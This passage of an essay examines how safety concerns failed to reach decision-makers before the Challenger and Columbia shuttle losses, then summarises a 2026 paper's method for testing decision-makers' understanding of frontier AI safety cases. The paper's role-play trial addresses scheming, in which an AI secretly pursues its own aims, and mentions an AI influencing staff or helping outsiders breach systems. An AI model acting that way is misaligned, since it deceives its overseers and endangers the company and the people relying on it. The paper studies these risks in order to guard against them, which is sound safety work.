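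The two accounts lead to different remedies. If the main trouble was silence, NASA needed a rule that sends every objection to the top. That rule might not have been enough if the trouble was the slow acceptance of damage, because the people at the top might have accepted it as well. There is some evidence for this. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed briefing that listed every earlier case of O-ring erosion and called the seals a critical matter. The briefing concluded that it was safe to keep flying, and the flights continued.

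### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia shortly after launch. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. The investigating board concluded that failures in NASA's organisation had contributed to both this accident and the loss of Challenger.

The foam strike was shared information. Cameras had recorded it, and managers discussed it while the shuttle was in orbit. Nobody knew whether it had made a hole. Engineers tried to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers saw no need for them and stopped the request. One engineer wrote a strongly worded message about this and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it to the managers.

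So the same step failed in somewhat different ways. Before Challenger's launch, the facts that supported waiting already existed but did not reach the people with authority. In Columbia's case, the group would have lacked the most important fact even if its members had shared everything they knew. A competent reasoner with all that knowledge would have asked for the pictures, so the failure was in not seeking evidence.

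In both cases, the burden of proof fell on the people who were worried. Columbia's engineers had to show that they needed the pictures, but without them they could not show that the wing was damaged. Both times, the concerns also lost force as they moved up the organisation. Columbia's managers heard that engineers had analysed the strike and found no danger to the flight, but they heard much less about how uncertain the analysis was.

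### What hindsight does to this evidence

Everyone who testified about Challenger knew how the flight had ended. In experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975), people who were told the outcome of a historical episode judged that it had been more likely than people who were not told, and they were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had affected their judgement. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the Commission's verdict as a failure to prevent "a predictable accident", but it is easier to call an accident predictable after it has happened.

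The same caution applies to the Commission's statement that the launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Thomas testified that with that information he would not have launched below 53°F, and Lucas said he would have objected. They may be right, but they were speaking to a public inquiry after seven deaths, about a choice they had never faced. Mulloy and Hardy made that choice knowing most of the facts, and they supported the launch once Thiokol had changed its advice.

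Accident investigations also have a selection problem, because investigators study disasters and rarely look at the meetings where somebody stayed silent and nothing happened. Suppose engineers object before 20 of 100 launches, all 100 go ahead, and the only disaster is among those 20. The accident report describes an ignored warning, but the other 19 warnings came before safe flights. Stopping all 20 launches might still be the right policy, because losing a crew is far worse than a delay, but readers can't tell from the accident report alone how many delays the policy would cause.

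Marshall waived the O-ring restriction for six flights before Challenger, and all six returned safely. If the risk on the last morning was 13%, then 87 out of 100 such launches would have succeeded. The decision to launch would have been just as bad in those cases, but no commission would have investigated it.

Some of the evidence is less vulnerable to hindsight bias because people wrote it before the accident. The Online Ethics Center reproduces a memo that Boisjoly sent to Lund on 31 July 1985 to make sure management knew how serious the O-ring erosion was. In a fax the night before the launch, Kilminster stated that colder O-rings are harder and that harder ones take longer to seat, and then recommended launching. These documents are good evidence of who knew what and where the information stopped, but they cannot show how often a different protocol would have saved a flight.

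### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

Lucas had read Kilminster's fax before the launch, and the signed document reassured him even though he did not know why the engineers were worried. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way to prevent a similar problem in decisions about frontier AI, the most capable systems. They start from the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Writing a good safety case used to show that somebody understood the system. They argue that it may no longer show this, because schedules are tight and AI tools can write fluent documents.

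Their method adds two documents. In the Understanding Basis, experts explain why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. They check whether the argument is coherent and based on evidence, whether its simplifications are close enough to the truth, and whether it agrees with outside sources. The document also includes prompts for finding faults, such as whether the case omits awkward facts or plays down the views of experts who disagree.

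The decision-maker writes the Personal Understanding Statement. It claims that he or she understands four things well enough to decide:

- the argument that the system is safe
- the system and its surroundings
- the decision and what follows if it is wrong
- why this is the right decision to be taking, and not some alternative

The decision-maker has to be able to reason about, explain, challenge and revise each of these, and predict what would change under different conditions. Two proposed tests are defending the case without help from software and finding the flaw in a plausible piece of automated output.

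Nobody can understand every part of a complicated system, so the statement lets the decision-maker rely on others. For each part, the decision-maker says either "I can defend this myself" or "I rely on somebody else, for these reasons". A register lists what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must learn it, justify relying on someone else, or not decide.

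Under these rules, Lucas would have had to say why he trusted the fax. He might then have asked whether the engineers who raised the concern had changed their minds, and they had not. This is speculation, and he could instead have written that Thiokol knew its own boosters best.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. Its chief executive wants to use an AI agent to write the robots' software. A team of four, with a research leader and the method's developer, played the experts and the decision-maker. They focused on the risk of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims.

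The team began with a published safety case from Google DeepMind, but it did not fit. That case covered use inside Google and severe harm, which the team put at more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team could not make a case for the original plan, so they changed the system, added controls, and replaced the decision to deploy with a decision about whether to invest in more controls and evidence.

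Some of the checks revealed things the team had missed. When they compared their case with official British guidance on dishonest employees, they noticed that their case ignored the possibility that the AI could influence staff or help an outsider get into the company's systems. Writing the personal statements also made team members admit to gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the Understanding Basis. This is encouraging, but the person who developed the method was among those who judged it.

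The proposal has been tried only as a role-play. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding for all four topics and all five abilities, but they acknowledge that nobody took them. They do not yet know whether the tests are practical or whether they measure understanding. They also leave open how a chief executive could justify relying on a technical director who relies on a research head who relies on the safety engineers, a chain much like the one Challenger's managers were in.

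Even a good test of understanding would cover only the information that reaches the decision-maker. Someone who had seen only Kilminster's fax could learn to explain its reasoning, predict what followed from it and defend it under questioning without knowing that the engineers in Utah wanted to wait.
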